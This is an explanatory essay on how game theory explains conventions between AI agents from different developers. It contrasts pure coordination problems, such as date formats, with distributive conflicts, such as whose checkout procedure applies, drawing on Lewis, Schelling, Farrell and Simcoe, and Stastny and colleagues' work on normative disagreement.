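# Pure coordination and distributive conflict in conventions for AI agents

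## Conventions, coordination games and AI agents from different developers

A convention is a pattern of behavior that people or agents follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another pattern would also have worked. Driving on the right is an example. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and they need conventions when agents from different companies deal with each other. Companies published several such conventions in 2025 and 2026. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why some conventions are easy to reach and others are not.

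Suppose an AI agent that books travel for its user asks a hotel chain's agent for a room on 05/12/2026. If the travel company writes the day first and the hotel chain reads the month first, a traveller who wanted a room on 5 December gets one on 12 May. Neither company cares which order they use, as long as they both use the same one. The agents also need a rule on whose checkout procedure applies. Each company prefers its own, because the procedure determines who keeps the customer's card details and who handles a refund, but would rather use the other's than lose the sale.

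### Reading a payoff table

A developer is the company or group that builds an agent and decides how it behaves. The two companies here are developer A and developer B. A payoff table lists A's options down the side and B's along the top. Each cell shows the payoffs for one combination of choices, with A's payoff first and B's second.

| Date format | B: day first | B: month first |
|---|---|---|
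| **A: day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers represent how much each party likes the result, and they need not be exact. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis treated payoffs as only rough indications of how strong someone's preferences are.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The top left cell, where both write the day first, is an equilibrium because either player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The bottom right, where both write the month first, is an equilibrium for the same reason. The top right is not an equilibrium, because A gets 0 there and could get 1 by switching to month first, and the bottom left fails in the same way. Lewis described the idea in terms of regret, saying that at an equilibrium nobody regrets their own choice on learning what the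 others chose.

A second test is whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Both matches in the table pass, and both mismatches fail because moving from a mismatch to a match helps everyone.

The two tests can give different results. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hares, because neither gains by switching alone, but both would be better off hunting the stag together. Developers are in much the same position when they are stuck with a clumsy old message format because each is waiting for the others to move to a better one.

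The date table is a game of pure coordination because it has more than one equilibrium, the players do badly if they aim at different ones, and no player cares which one they reach. The checkout rule needs a table with different payoffs.

| Checkout rule | B: A's procedure | B: B's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **A: A's procedure** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: B's procedure** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to dine together but have different favourite restaurants. As before, both matches are equilibria. Both are also Pareto-optimal, but A gets 3 from one and 2 from the other, while B gets 2 from the first and 3 from the second. This is distributive conflict, in which everyone prefers some shared answer to none but the parties rank the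 shared answers differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), the source of the numbers in both tables, calls such a game a bargaining problem.

The difference between 3 and 2 is smaller than the difference between 2 and 0, but it changes what a developer should do when it is unsure what the other will choose. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B choosing A's preferred option or, in the date game, where A has no preference, to B writing the day first. In the date game, writing the day first has an expected payoff of *p* and writing the month first has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*, so A should write the day first if *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, A can toss a coin, and if both developers do so, they match half the time. In the checkout game, A's own procedure has an expected payoff of 3*p* and B's has an expected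 payoff of 2(1 − *p*), so A should choose its own whenever *p* is above 0.4. The same calculation applies to B. If each developer thinks the other is as likely to yield as not, both will therefore choose their own procedures and fail to match.

The bar can also rise without any conflict of interest. In one of Lewis's examples, both players get the same payoff in every cell, so their interests coincide exactly. Each gets 3 if both choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second. Each loses 26 if A chooses the first and B the second, and gets 0 if A chooses the second and B the first.

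Let *p* now be the probability A assigns to B choosing the first option. For A, the first option is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) on average and the second is worth 1 − *p*, so the first is better only when *p* is above 0.9. A new payment format that could send money to the wrong account if the other side misread it would put a developer in that position, even if nobody disagreed about which format to use.

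### Focal points

Nothing in the date table favours one match over the other. People facing such a table often succeed anyway, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how in 1960. He asked subjects to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if the two could not confer. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning one that stands out to all the players, so that each expects the others to choose it.

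A focal point need not be the best answer, or even a good one. In *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Guala describes a game in which two people each pick a digit from 0 to 9 and win money if they pick the same one, and a surprising number pick zero. He also ran an experiment in which groups of three had to choose the same one of two buttons, Red on the left and Blue on the right. In the first round, 93 of 141 subjects chose Red. Guala explains this partly by people's tendency to look first at the left-hand button and the fact that they are more likely to choose what they looked at first.

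The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that noticing a conspicuous option gives nobody a reason to choose it, because the others may not choose it. Lewis had an answer to this. Some people may pick the conspicuous option as a last resort, others may expect them to, and others may expect that expectation. Any mixture of these would be enough for them to coordinate. Guala's result suggests that some people do pick the conspicuous option as a last resort. But that result depends on a habit his subjects shared, and agents from different developers may not have such a habit in common.

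Past success is the most common source of focal points. If two agents got a booking right last week by writing the day first, writing the day first is the obvious thing to do today. Precedent can be ambiguous, though. Lewis imagined a telephone call that cuts off, after which the person who placed it rings back. The next day the other person places the call, and it cuts off again. The precedent could mean that the same person should ring back as before, or that whoever placed the call should. Last week's booking is ambiguous in the same way if day first happened to be the travel company's format, because the precedent could be "write the day first" or "use the buyer's format". More examples usually resolve the ambiguity.

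Developers, unlike Schelling's subjects, can usually talk to each other. Lewis treated agreement as an especially good way to produce matching expectations, and noted that it need not involve a binding promise. For the date format, A only has to state its intention, because once B believes that A will write the day first, B wants to do so too. At checkout, such a statement is also an attempt to get the better payoff, and B has a reason to respond with a competing statement.

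### Lewis's definition of convention

Lewis built his account of convention on these games, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The definition concerns a population, a recurring situation among its members, and a regularity in their behavior. For example, the population could be the developers whose agents exchange bookings, the situation could be sending a date, and the regularity could be writing the day first. That regularity is a convention if the following five clauses hold whenever the situation arises, and if it is common knowledge that they do.

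1. *Everyone conforms.* Every developer's agent writes the day first.
2. *Everyone expects everyone else to conform.* B builds its agent to read 05/12 as 5 December because it expects A's agent to mean that.
3. *Everyone has approximately the same preferences over all the possible combinations of choices.* Both developers like either match and dislike either mismatch (the checkout rule puts this clause under strain).
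4. *Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but at most one do.* If a single developer still writes the month first, the others want it to change, and so does that developer.
5. *Everyone would prefer that all conform to some alternative, provided that all but at most one conformed to that.* Had nearly every developer written the month first, they would all want the last one to do the same. The alternative has to be incompatible with the actual regularity, as it is here: one date field cannot follow both orders.

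The fourth clause covers other people's conduct as well as one's own. Lewis gives the example of a party where the guests want to dress like the majority but also want a few badly dressed people to sneer at. If they all dress alike, none of them wishes to have dressed differently, so the result is an equilibrium. Lewis would not call it a convention, because the guests would prefer that a few others dressed badly. A developer that writes the standard format but hopes a small rival will get it wrong also fails the clause.

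The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary only in a limited sense, because the alternative need not be equally good. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. The other party could have done so a little less conveniently, since the caller was more likely to remember the number. Penalties don't make a convention any less conventional either. Police may fine people for driving on the left, but a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too. For the same reason, a booking site that rejects month-first dates would make little difference, provided that developers cared more about matching each other than about the rejection.

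Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Lewis's Notion of a Convention*, Coleman explains that Lewis thought a state of affairs could produce common knowledge of a fact if everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds, it indicates to everyone that the others have reason to believe this too, and it indicates the fact to everyone. A format specification on a public website can meet these conditions if every developer knows that the others consult it. Identical private letters telling each developer to write the day first cannot produce common knowledge, because no recipient can tell who else got one.

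Taken literally, the definition would fail if even one agent had a bug. Lewis's final version therefore replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone" and allows occasional exceptions to its clauses. Tyler Burge raised a deeper objection. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional. His argument also seems right for a developer that copied its date format from a software library without ever learning that other formats exist. What matters is that another format would have worked, whether or not the developer knows it.

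In 1975 Lewis revised the fourth clause so that expecting others to conform only has to give each person a good reason to conform too. That reason can be for believing something as well as for doing something, so the definition can cover a listener's trust in what a speaker says.

### Who the players are

So far the players have been the developers, although the agents exchange the messages. Stastny and colleagues also model the developers as the players. Their "principals" train machine-learning systems separately and offline, then release them into a setting where they meet. For instance, two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them without coordinating beforehand. Each principal chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the system has observed so far. The agent is this policy, so choosing an agent is the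 principal's move in the game.

The developers may therefore have made the important choice before their agents meet. If A trained its agent to write the day first and B trained its agent to read the month first, the booking can go wrong even if both agents do what they were trained to do.

Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, discuss the waggle dance, which honeybees use to signal where nectar is. Game theory can describe the dance as an equilibrium, and a different dance might have worked as well. But individual bees may have little alternative to dancing as they do, and in Lepore and Stone's view a hardwired regularity does not fit Lewis's account, because the bees could not have conformed to any other. An agent with a fixed date format is like the bee, but its developer could have chosen another format, and would have done so if it had expected the other developers to choose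 that one.

Developers are usually the players, but some agents can read a specification and change format in the middle of an exchange. Stastny and colleagues study norm-adaptive policies, which follow different norms in different circumstances. An agent that works out a format with an unfamiliar agent looks more like one of Lewis's players. Even so, its developer decided how far it may adapt and what it should try to get, and these choices matter more for the checkout rule than for the date format.

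The payoffs support the same conclusion. When the booking fails, the developers lose a sale or spend staff time on repairs, and the user arrives at a hotel that has no room for them, but the agent bears none of these losses. The failure can also harm people who deal with neither developer, such as another traveller whom the hotel turned away because it was holding a room for the wrong night. A table with two numbers in each cell counts harm to users only to the extent that it costs a developer money or damages its reputation, and it may leave out the other traveller.

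## How to tell pure coordination from distributive conflict

Real parties' interests rarely match as exactly as they do in the date table. The travel company might slightly prefer to write the day first, and the hotel chain the month first, because that is what their staff are used to. Schelling proposed treating games as a spectrum from pure coordination to pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Lewis put his coordination problems at or near the coordination end and set a condition for how near they must be.

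### Lewis's condition

The condition is that coincidence of interest "predominates", meaning that the largest gap between the two players' payoffs within any cell is small compared with the gaps between payoffs in different cells. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet and care a little about where. The largest gap is 0.5 within a cell and 1.5 between cells. Lewis allows rescaling the payoffs before comparing them, for instance by doubling all of one player's numbers, because the units are arbitrary.

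In the checkout game, payoffs differ by at most 1 within a cell (3 against 2) and by at most 3 between cells (3 against 0), the same ratio as in Lewis's example. The game is therefore a coordination problem in Lewis's sense, although the two companies prefer different procedures. If each company instead got 10 from its own procedure and 1 from the other's, the largest gap would be 9 within a cell and 10 between cells. It would be hard to call 9 small compared with 10, but Lewis gave no figure at which a gap stops being small.

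Lewis's definition also requires a coordination problem to have at least two proper coordination equilibria. At a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one player, including themselves, had acted differently. The equilibrium is proper if each player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The severe version meets this requirement as well as the mild one, because even with payoffs of 10 and 1, any single switch from either match leaves both companies with nothing. Lewis's class therefore includes pure coordination and some distributive conflict. The date game and the mild checkout game both belong to it, but the severe checkout game may not.

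Lewis's definition of a convention is stricter, because its third clause requires the players to have approximately the same preferences over all combinations of choices. Coleman explains the clause with a game in which one player can gain by tricking the other. Each player has three options, and there are two good matches. The first player convinces the second that it will play its part in one of them. The second fears a mismatch that would give it nothing, so it chooses a safe option. The first then switches to an option that gives it far more against that safe choice, and they miss both good matches.

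That trick does not work in the checkout game. If the hotel chain believes that the travel company will use the chain's procedure, and prepares for that, the travel company gets 2 by keeping its word and 0 by breaking it. Coleman's example is a reason to exclude some games with conflicting interests, but not this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* sets out Lewis's later definition, which has no clause about similar preferences but still requires people to prefer that everyone conform.

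Critics have objected that Lewis's account of convention leaves out conflicts of interest. In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Bruno Verbeek (2008) considers this objection as it applies to morality. The critics argue that conventions of language cover situations without such conflicts, whereas moral norms guide people mainly where interests conflict. Verbeek replies that conventions can also arise where interests conflict, and he drops the third clause of Lewis's account as too restrictive.

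Without that clause, the checkout rule fits the definition easily. Suppose the buyer's procedure has become the usual one. The hotel chain expects the travel company to use it and would rather conform than lose the sale. Both companies would also have conformed to the seller's procedure if that had been usual. Even Lewis's cut-off telephone call can involve a conflict of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, whoever rings back pays for the call, so each person gets 2 by waiting while the other rings and 1 by ringing while the other waits. The encyclopedia calls this an impure coordination problem.

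### The private benefit of winning

Lewis's comparison combines several things that a developer would want to know separately. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, distinguish them in a model of how firms choose technical standards. *C* is what a firm gets from compatibility, whichever standard wins, and *B* is what it gets if each firm keeps to its own standard. *D*, the private benefit, is the extra a firm gets when its own favourite wins. The payoffs for checkout are as follows, with 0 for the odd case in which each company adopts the other's procedure.

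| Checkout rule | Hotel chain: travel company's procedure | Hotel chain: own procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel company: own procedure** | *C* + *D*, *C* | *B*, *B* |
| **Travel company: hotel chain's procedure** | 0, 0 | *C*, *C* + *D* |

A match is an equilibrium as long as *C* is greater than *B*, because the company that gave way gets *C* and would get *B* if it went back to its own procedure. The size of the private benefit, *D*, does not affect this condition, but a larger *D* gives the companies more reason to fight over which match to reach.

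Suppose *C* is 2 and *B* is 0. If *D* is 0.1, a company gets 2.1 from its own procedure and 2 from the other's, so the companies have little to argue about. Farrell and Simcoe expect many ways of choosing to work well in this case. If *D* is 1, the payoffs are 3 and 2, as in the original checkout game, and each company has a substantial reason to hold out.

Now let *B* be 3, with *C* at 2 and *D* at 1. This could happen if the companies seldom dealt with each other and each had a procedure that suited its own customers. A company that adopted the other's procedure would get 2 but could get 3 by keeping its own, so neither match is an equilibrium. Together they get 6 by using separate procedures and 5 by sharing one, so they don't need a shared procedure. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) gives the example of programming languages, many of which suit particular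 tasks, such as processing text or searching a database.

Sharing a procedure can be better overall even when *B* is above *C*. If *D* rises to 3, sharing gives the winner 5 and the loser 2, for a total of 7, compared with 6 if they use separate procedures. The winner could compensate the loser and still be better off, but without that payment the loser would leave.

The value of going alone also matters when it is less than *C*. Let *p* be the probability that the other company gives way. Insisting is worth (*C* + *D*)*p* + *B*(1 − *p*) on average, and giving way is worth *C*(1 − *p*). A company should therefore insist whenever

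*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (2*C* + *D* − *B*).

With *C* at 2, *D* at 1 and *B* at 0, this gives the threshold of 0.4 from the original checkout game. If *B* rises to 1, perhaps because staff can complete some bookings by phone, the threshold falls to 0.25. A company with a tolerable fallback should insist even when it thinks the other will probably insist too.

Farrell and Simcoe identify several sources of private benefit. A firm with many existing users wants a standard that saves it from upgrading them. A firm that is ahead in building a product wants a standard that lets it ship before its rivals, and a firm with a patent wants a standard that others must pay to use. Firms may also disagree about how much to standardise, since each tends to favour common rules for the parts that complement its technology and freedom to differ where it has a technical edge. The hotel chain might accept a common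 format for room descriptions but oppose one for loyalty discounts if its discount system were better than its rivals'.

### Choosing independently

Game theorists use the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark for how often the companies would match if each had to choose without any precedent, focal point or discussion to go on. In this equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change strategy.

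Let *a* be what a company gets from its favourite match and *b* what it gets from the other match, with 0 for any mismatch. In Farrell and Simcoe's notation, *a* is *C* + *D*, *b* is *C*, and *B* is 0. Suppose the hotel chain gives way with probability *y*. The travel company then expects *ay* from insisting and *b*(1 − *y*) from giving way. If either were larger, it would always choose that option, so it is willing to choose at random only if

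*ay* = *b*(1 − *y*), which means that *y* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The same reasoning applies to the travel company. Each therefore gives way with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*) and insists with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). They match if exactly one gives way, which can happen in two ways, so the chance of a match is

2 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*) = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)².

Each company's expected payoff is *ay*, or *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This is less than *b* because *a*/(*a* + *b*) is less than one. Each company therefore does worse on average than it would by settling for the match it likes less.

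| Favourite match, other match | Chance of a match | Expected payoff for each | Payoff from the less-favoured match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 48% | 1.20 | 2 |
| 2, 1 | 44% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10, 1 | 17% | 0.91 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example with payoffs of 2 and 1, in which two diners prefer different restaurants. With payoffs of 10 and 1, two companies fail to coordinate mainly because neither gives way. Both insist 83% of the time, and both give way less than 1% of the time. With payoffs of 3 and 2, both insist 36% of the time and both give way 16% of the time.

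These percentages are not forecasts because, as Verbeek points out, a player whose opponent follows the equilibrium probabilities can expect the same payoff from either option, and so has no positive reason to follow its own probabilities. The benchmark also understates how much mild conflict can matter, since it shows the chance of a match falling only from 50% to 48%. Players in the date game can usually do much better than 50% by following a precedent or talking. In the checkout game, each company has a reason to resist a precedent that favours the other, and even small payoff differences can disrupt coordination on focal points among people in the laboratory.

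A low chance of a match is also less serious when a mismatch does little harm. Suppose an adapter, which is software that translates between two conventions, raises *B* from 0 to 1.8 in the checkout game. The equilibrium chance of giving way, which equals the threshold for insisting, is now 0.0625, and the companies match less than 12% of the time. Each still expects a payoff of about 1.88, compared with 1.2 without the adapter.

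### Questions to put to the parties

Developers rarely know each other's payoffs, but some questions can reveal them, such as whether any party would pay to change the shared answer. In the original date game, if everyone already wrote the day first and could switch for free, neither company would pay to change. If both used the travel company's checkout procedure, the hotel chain would pay up to 1 to change to its own, and the travel company would pay up to 1 to prevent it.

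Willingness to pay indicates distributive conflict only when the parties would pay for opposing outcomes. Two hunters stuck catching hares might both pay to move to the stag hunt, but they have no distributive conflict because they want the same change. When the parties do want opposing outcomes, the amount each would pay to get its favourite is *D*. This can be compared with *C* − *B*, the amount each would pay to avoid having no shared answer. In the checkout game, *D* is 1 and *C* − *B* is 2. In the severe version, *D* is 9 and *C* − *B* is 1.

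Another test is whether each party would be as happy to let its rival choose as to toss a coin. Everyone would be in the date game, but neither company would be in the checkout game, where a toss is worth 2.5 on average to each and letting the other choose is worth only 2. Asking whether they would accept a toss is less informative, because everyone would accept one in the date game and both companies would accept one in the checkout game if the alternative were no agreement.

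A party might refuse the coin toss. If the travel company thinks it has a 90% chance of getting its way by arguing, and that the hotel chain will otherwise get its way, it expects 2.9 from arguing and has no reason to toss a coin. It might also believe that one procedure is really better, in which case a coin is a poor way to choose. A party that agrees to the toss may still reject the result. With *C* at 2, *D* at 3 and *B* at 3, the toss is worth 3.5 and going alone is worth 3, so both companies would agree to the toss. The loser would then get only 2, so it would do better to go alone.

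For that reason, we should also ask whether any party prefers no convention to the rival's. Such a party ranks *B* above *C*, and the others cannot count on it to follow a rival's standard without compensation. Some parties may prefer no convention to any convention. Simcoe and Watson compare this to the game of "pesky little brother", in which one player wants to match and the other wants to get away. For example, a small developer may want its agents to work with those of a dominant developer that would rather keep its users to itself. No combination of definite choices is then an equilibrium, because the dominant developer wants to switch whenever they match and the small one wants to switch whenever they don't.

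Players may fail to adopt a shared standard even when all of them would be better off with one. Simcoe and Watson give an example with three players, each of whom favours a different standard. A player gets $2 for every player who uses its chosen standard, itself included, and $3 more if the standard is its favourite. If each uses its favourite, each gets $5. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to another's standard would get only $4. But if all three used the same standard, whichever it was, the player who favoured it would get $9 and the other two would get $6 each, so all three would be better off. Someone who looked only at what the players did might wrongly conclude that they did not want a shared standard.

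Any answer to these questions may be dishonest. The hotel chain has reason to say that its own procedure is safer, and that it would rather lose the sale than use the travel company's, since the travel company may then give way. Farrell and Simcoe note that when performance is hard to measure, firms and users become more sceptical of what interested parties say about the designs they favour. An offer of money is better evidence than a statement of preference, because a developer that exaggerates its preference may have to pay what it offered.

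### Rules that parties gain by breaking

In both the date game and the checkout game, nobody wants to break the rule once the others follow it. In some other agreements, a party can gain by breaking the rule while the others follow it. Suppose the two companies agree that their agents will query each other's booking systems no more than once a minute, so that both systems stay fast. Each company gets 2 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both ignore it. If only one ignores it, that company gets 3 and the other gets 0.

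This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets a higher payoff by ignoring the limit, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to ignore it. Both prefer the limit to a free-for-all, so they can easily agree on the rule but have difficulty keeping to it. Checkout has the opposite difficulty. The economist Timothy Simcoe observes in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) that compatibility standards enforce themselves but are hard to establish. A developer can therefore ask whether it would gain by secretly breaking the rule while everyone else kept it. If it would, the agreement needs monitoring or penalties as well as a choice of rule.

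Verbeek uses the prisoner's dilemma to test his claim that conventions can arise despite conflicts of interest. His example, from Hume, is two farmers who each need help with the harvest but would rather not give any. In a single harvest neither helps, and this is not a convention, because each would refuse whatever the other did. Verbeek then supposes that after each harvest there is a probability *p* that the farmers will face each other again. One possible strategy is tit-for-tat, which means helping the first time and then copying the other farmer's last choice.

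With the same payoffs as in the query example, a farmer who plays tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat expects

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*).

A farmer who never helps gets 3 the first time and 1 every time after, for an expected total of 2 + 1/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 this total is 7, compared with 10 for tit-for-tat. Verbeek says that tit-for-tat is the better reply as long as *p* is above one third, but by his formulas *p* must be above one half.

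Even then, tit-for-tat does not quite meet Lewis's fourth clause. Against a farmer who plays it, a neighbour who always helps does just as well, so nobody has a reason to prefer that the neighbour play tit-for-tat too. Verbeek therefore supposes that farmers sometimes make mistakes, and considers a rule under which a farmer who wrongly refuses to help loses good standing and regains it by helping once, whatever the other does. Verbeek argues that, if mistakes are rare, this rule is the only best reply to itself. Never helping is also stable, so the farmers have an alternative, and the rule counts as a convention once the clause about similar preferences is dropped.

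Verbeek answers the critics who thought that conventions could not survive a strong temptation to cheat. The argument is less relevant to the checkout rule, because the farmers do not disagree about which pattern of mutual help to adopt. Each wants to receive help without giving it. Two companies bargaining over checkout might face both disagreement and the temptation to cheat if, for example, the agreed procedure also required each to delete customers' card details that it would rather keep.

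### How investment creates a conflict

A pure coordination problem can later become a distributive conflict. Suppose each company gets 2 if both use the same date format, whichever it is, and nothing if their formats differ. Before they meet, the travel company builds its systems to write the day first, and the hotel chain builds its to write the month first. Let *r* be the cost to either company of rebuilding now.

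If both settle on day first, the travel company gets 2 and the hotel chain gets 2 − *r*. If both settle on month first, the payoffs are reversed. In Farrell and Simcoe's notation, *D* has risen from 0 to *r* and *C* has fallen from 2 to 2 − *r*. When *r* is 0, the companies still have a pure coordination problem. When *r* is between 0 and 2, they have a distributive conflict over which format to use, which neither cared about before. When *r* is above 2, neither would rebuild without compensation, although a shared format would still be worth more in total than no shared format if *r* were below 4.

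If *r* = 1, a company that rebuilds while the other stays put gets 1. If both rebuild, they swap formats, still do not match, and each lose 1. Each should now stay put if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will rebuild. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a match is 37.5%, compared with 50% before they built anything.

The conflict arises only because the companies invested in different formats. If the travel company had built for day first and the hotel chain had built nothing, the travel company would prefer day first and the hotel chain would accept either format. The amount already spent does not matter in itself. A system that cost millions but can change format with a single setting has an *r* close to zero, as does an agent that can read and follow a new specification.

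Rebuilding is also a one-off cost, so it matters less the longer the companies expect to deal with each other. A patent royalty, or control over who keeps the customer's card details, can keep benefiting one company for as long as the convention lasts.

American railways had a similar history with track gauge, the distance between the rails. Simcoe and Watson describe the early lines of the 1820s and 1830s as mostly point-to-point services whose builders experimented with different widths. Builders who did not expect to connect with other lines did not need a shared gauge. Later builders often copied neighbouring lines, so tracks were compatible within regions but not between them. By the 1860s at least 23 gauges were in use, and moving goods from one gauge to another often took a day or more. Simcoe and Watson do not attribute this variety to a contest between rival sponsors, though they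 presume that the companies in each region preferred their own gauge once they had it.

Redesign costs are also part of the private benefit in Simcoe's model of a standards committee. Each member sponsors a design, the designs improve each round, and the committee adopts one only if everyone agrees. Some delay is useful because the designs get better. Delay becomes excessive, on average, only if winning brings a private benefit and the winner would lose more from concessions than the losers would gain. Simcoe found evidence that private benefits slow agreement at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the Internet's technical standards. Its committees became slower to agree between 1993 and 2003, and he links the slowdown to conflicts created by the Internet's commercialisation.

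This is a reason to choose a convention before developers commit to different designs. Farrell and Simcoe report that some standards bodies start early in a technology's life. But firms have little incentive to contribute technology before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories.

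## The theory of choosing a convention when preferences conflict

Choosing early does not help when a private benefit exists from the start, as with control over customers' card details. The companies then need a way to choose between procedures that they rank differently. In the original checkout game, where the payoffs are 3 and 2, they can choose fairly by tossing a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. They agree that heads means the travel company's procedure and tails the hotel chain's, and both watch the toss. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by ignoring it, because a company that expects the other to use the winning procedure would get nothing by using the losing one.

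Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which the players base their choices on a signal and none gains by departing from it. Here both companies have to see the same signal. If each tossed its own coin in private, they would match half the time and each would expect only 1.25.

The companies could also take turns, using one procedure this month and the other the next. Each then averages 2.5 a month, apart from a small advantage to whichever goes first. If each month's payoff is worth 90% of the previous month's, the company that goes first gets about 25.3 in total and the other about 24.7. They can toss a coin to decide which goes first. The larger drawback is that both companies have to keep both procedures working. If they instead toss a coin once to choose a single procedure, they only have to maintain that one, but the loser has to use the procedure it likes less for as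 long as the convention lasts.

Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, whenever the players can get payoffs *a* and *b*, they can also get *b* and *a*. The checkout game is symmetric. They compare outcomes using welfare functions, which score an outcome for all parties together. A welfare function is impartial if the score stays the same when the players swap places. They argue that in a symmetric game every impartial welfare function recommends the fair coin. The sum of the payoffs recommends it only weakly, since the total is 5 whichever procedure the companies use.

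### When fair principles disagree

Now suppose the travel company's procedure is worth more to the travel company, which can use the card details to sell insurance later, than to the hotel chain, which would have to change how it handles refunds. The hotel chain's procedure is worth the same to both companies. These payoffs come from Stastny and colleagues' asymmetric game.

| Checkout rule | Hotel chain: travel company's procedure | Hotel chain: own procedure |
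|---|---|---|
| **Travel company: own procedure** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Travel company: hotel chain's procedure** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are still equilibria and still Pareto-optimal. The companies could also toss a coin, not necessarily a fair one, that selects the travel company's procedure with probability *q*. The travel company's expected payoff is then 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*, and the hotel chain's is *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*. Three well-known welfare functions lead to three different values of *q*.

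| Welfare function | Score | Best *q* | Travel company | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 4 + *q* | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Payoff of the worst-off | 2 − *q* | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash product | (2 + 2*q*)(2 − *q*) | ½ | 3 | 1.5 |

The worst-off rule depends only on the hotel chain's payoff because the hotel chain never gets more than the travel company. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement. Both companies get 0 without an agreement, so the Nash product is the product of their payoffs, which is 4 for either procedure and 4.5 for a fair coin.

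Maximizing the sum gives the most total benefit, and the worst-off rule protects whoever has least. Both require comparing one company's payoffs with the other's, but the Nash product does not. If we measured the hotel chain's payoffs in units half as large, its numbers would double, and the matches would be worth 4 and 2, or 2 and 4. The game would then be symmetric. The sum would be 6 for either procedure, the worst-off rule would switch to a fair coin, and the Nash product would still select one.

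The Nash product and the sum share the drawback that improving a procedure can leave someone worse off. Suppose the travel company's procedure were at first worth 2.5 to the travel company and 1 to the hotel chain. The hotel chain's procedure would have the higher sum, 4 against 3.5. If the travel company then improved its procedure until it was worth 4 to itself, the sum would favour that procedure, and the hotel chain would drop from 2 to 1 even though neither procedure had become worse for it.

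A fourth rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, avoids this by giving each party the same fraction of the most it could get. In the asymmetric game it also recommends a fair coin, because 3 is three quarters of 4 and 1.5 is three quarters of 2. But an option that nobody uses can affect its recommendation. If a third procedure gave the hotel chain 3 and the travel company nothing, the rule would change the coin's odds so that the travel company expected 2.4 and the hotel chain 1.8. The Nash product would still recommend 3 and 1.5. No rule on Stastny and colleagues' list has all the properties one might want.

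They call it normative disagreement when developers separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Suppose the travel company builds its agent to maximise the sum, and the hotel chain builds its agent to help the worst-off. Each agent uses its own company's procedure, and both companies get nothing. Each developer chose a respectable principle that also favoured its own side. If each had generously chosen the other's principle instead, the agents would still have used different procedures and failed to coordinate.

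It is hard to tell whether a party supports a principle because it finds it fair or because it benefits from it. The travel company will find the sum of payoffs persuasive, and it also has a reason to exaggerate the 4. Stastny and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. A developer can reduce the risk of failure by building an agent that accepts more than one principle, but a counterpart that accepts only one can exploit this. An agent willing to follow either the sum or the worst-off rule will end up following whichever one the other side insists on, as happened in Stastny and colleagues' training experiments.

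Welfare functions can at least rule out some outcomes. Suppose that one procedure gives the travel company 15 and the hotel chain 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The hotel chain prefers the second. But an impartial rule must score 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both companies would do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1. So no reasonable impartial rule ranks the second procedure above the first. This argument cannot decide between payoffs of 4 and 1 and payoffs of 2 and 2, so developers who cannot agree on a principle need another way to choose.

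### Committees and markets

Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988) compared three such procedures. In a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In their version of a market, the parties do not talk, and they coordinate only if one commits to its own standard first and the other follows. In the hybrid, they can negotiate but can also commit without waiting for agreement.

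Farrell and Simcoe's survey of the paths to compatibility describes choosing a standard by committee as a war of attrition, a game in which each side holds out until one gives way. It describes choosing through the market as a game of grab-the-dollar, in which a player gains by reaching for the dollar alone but both players lose if they reach for it together.

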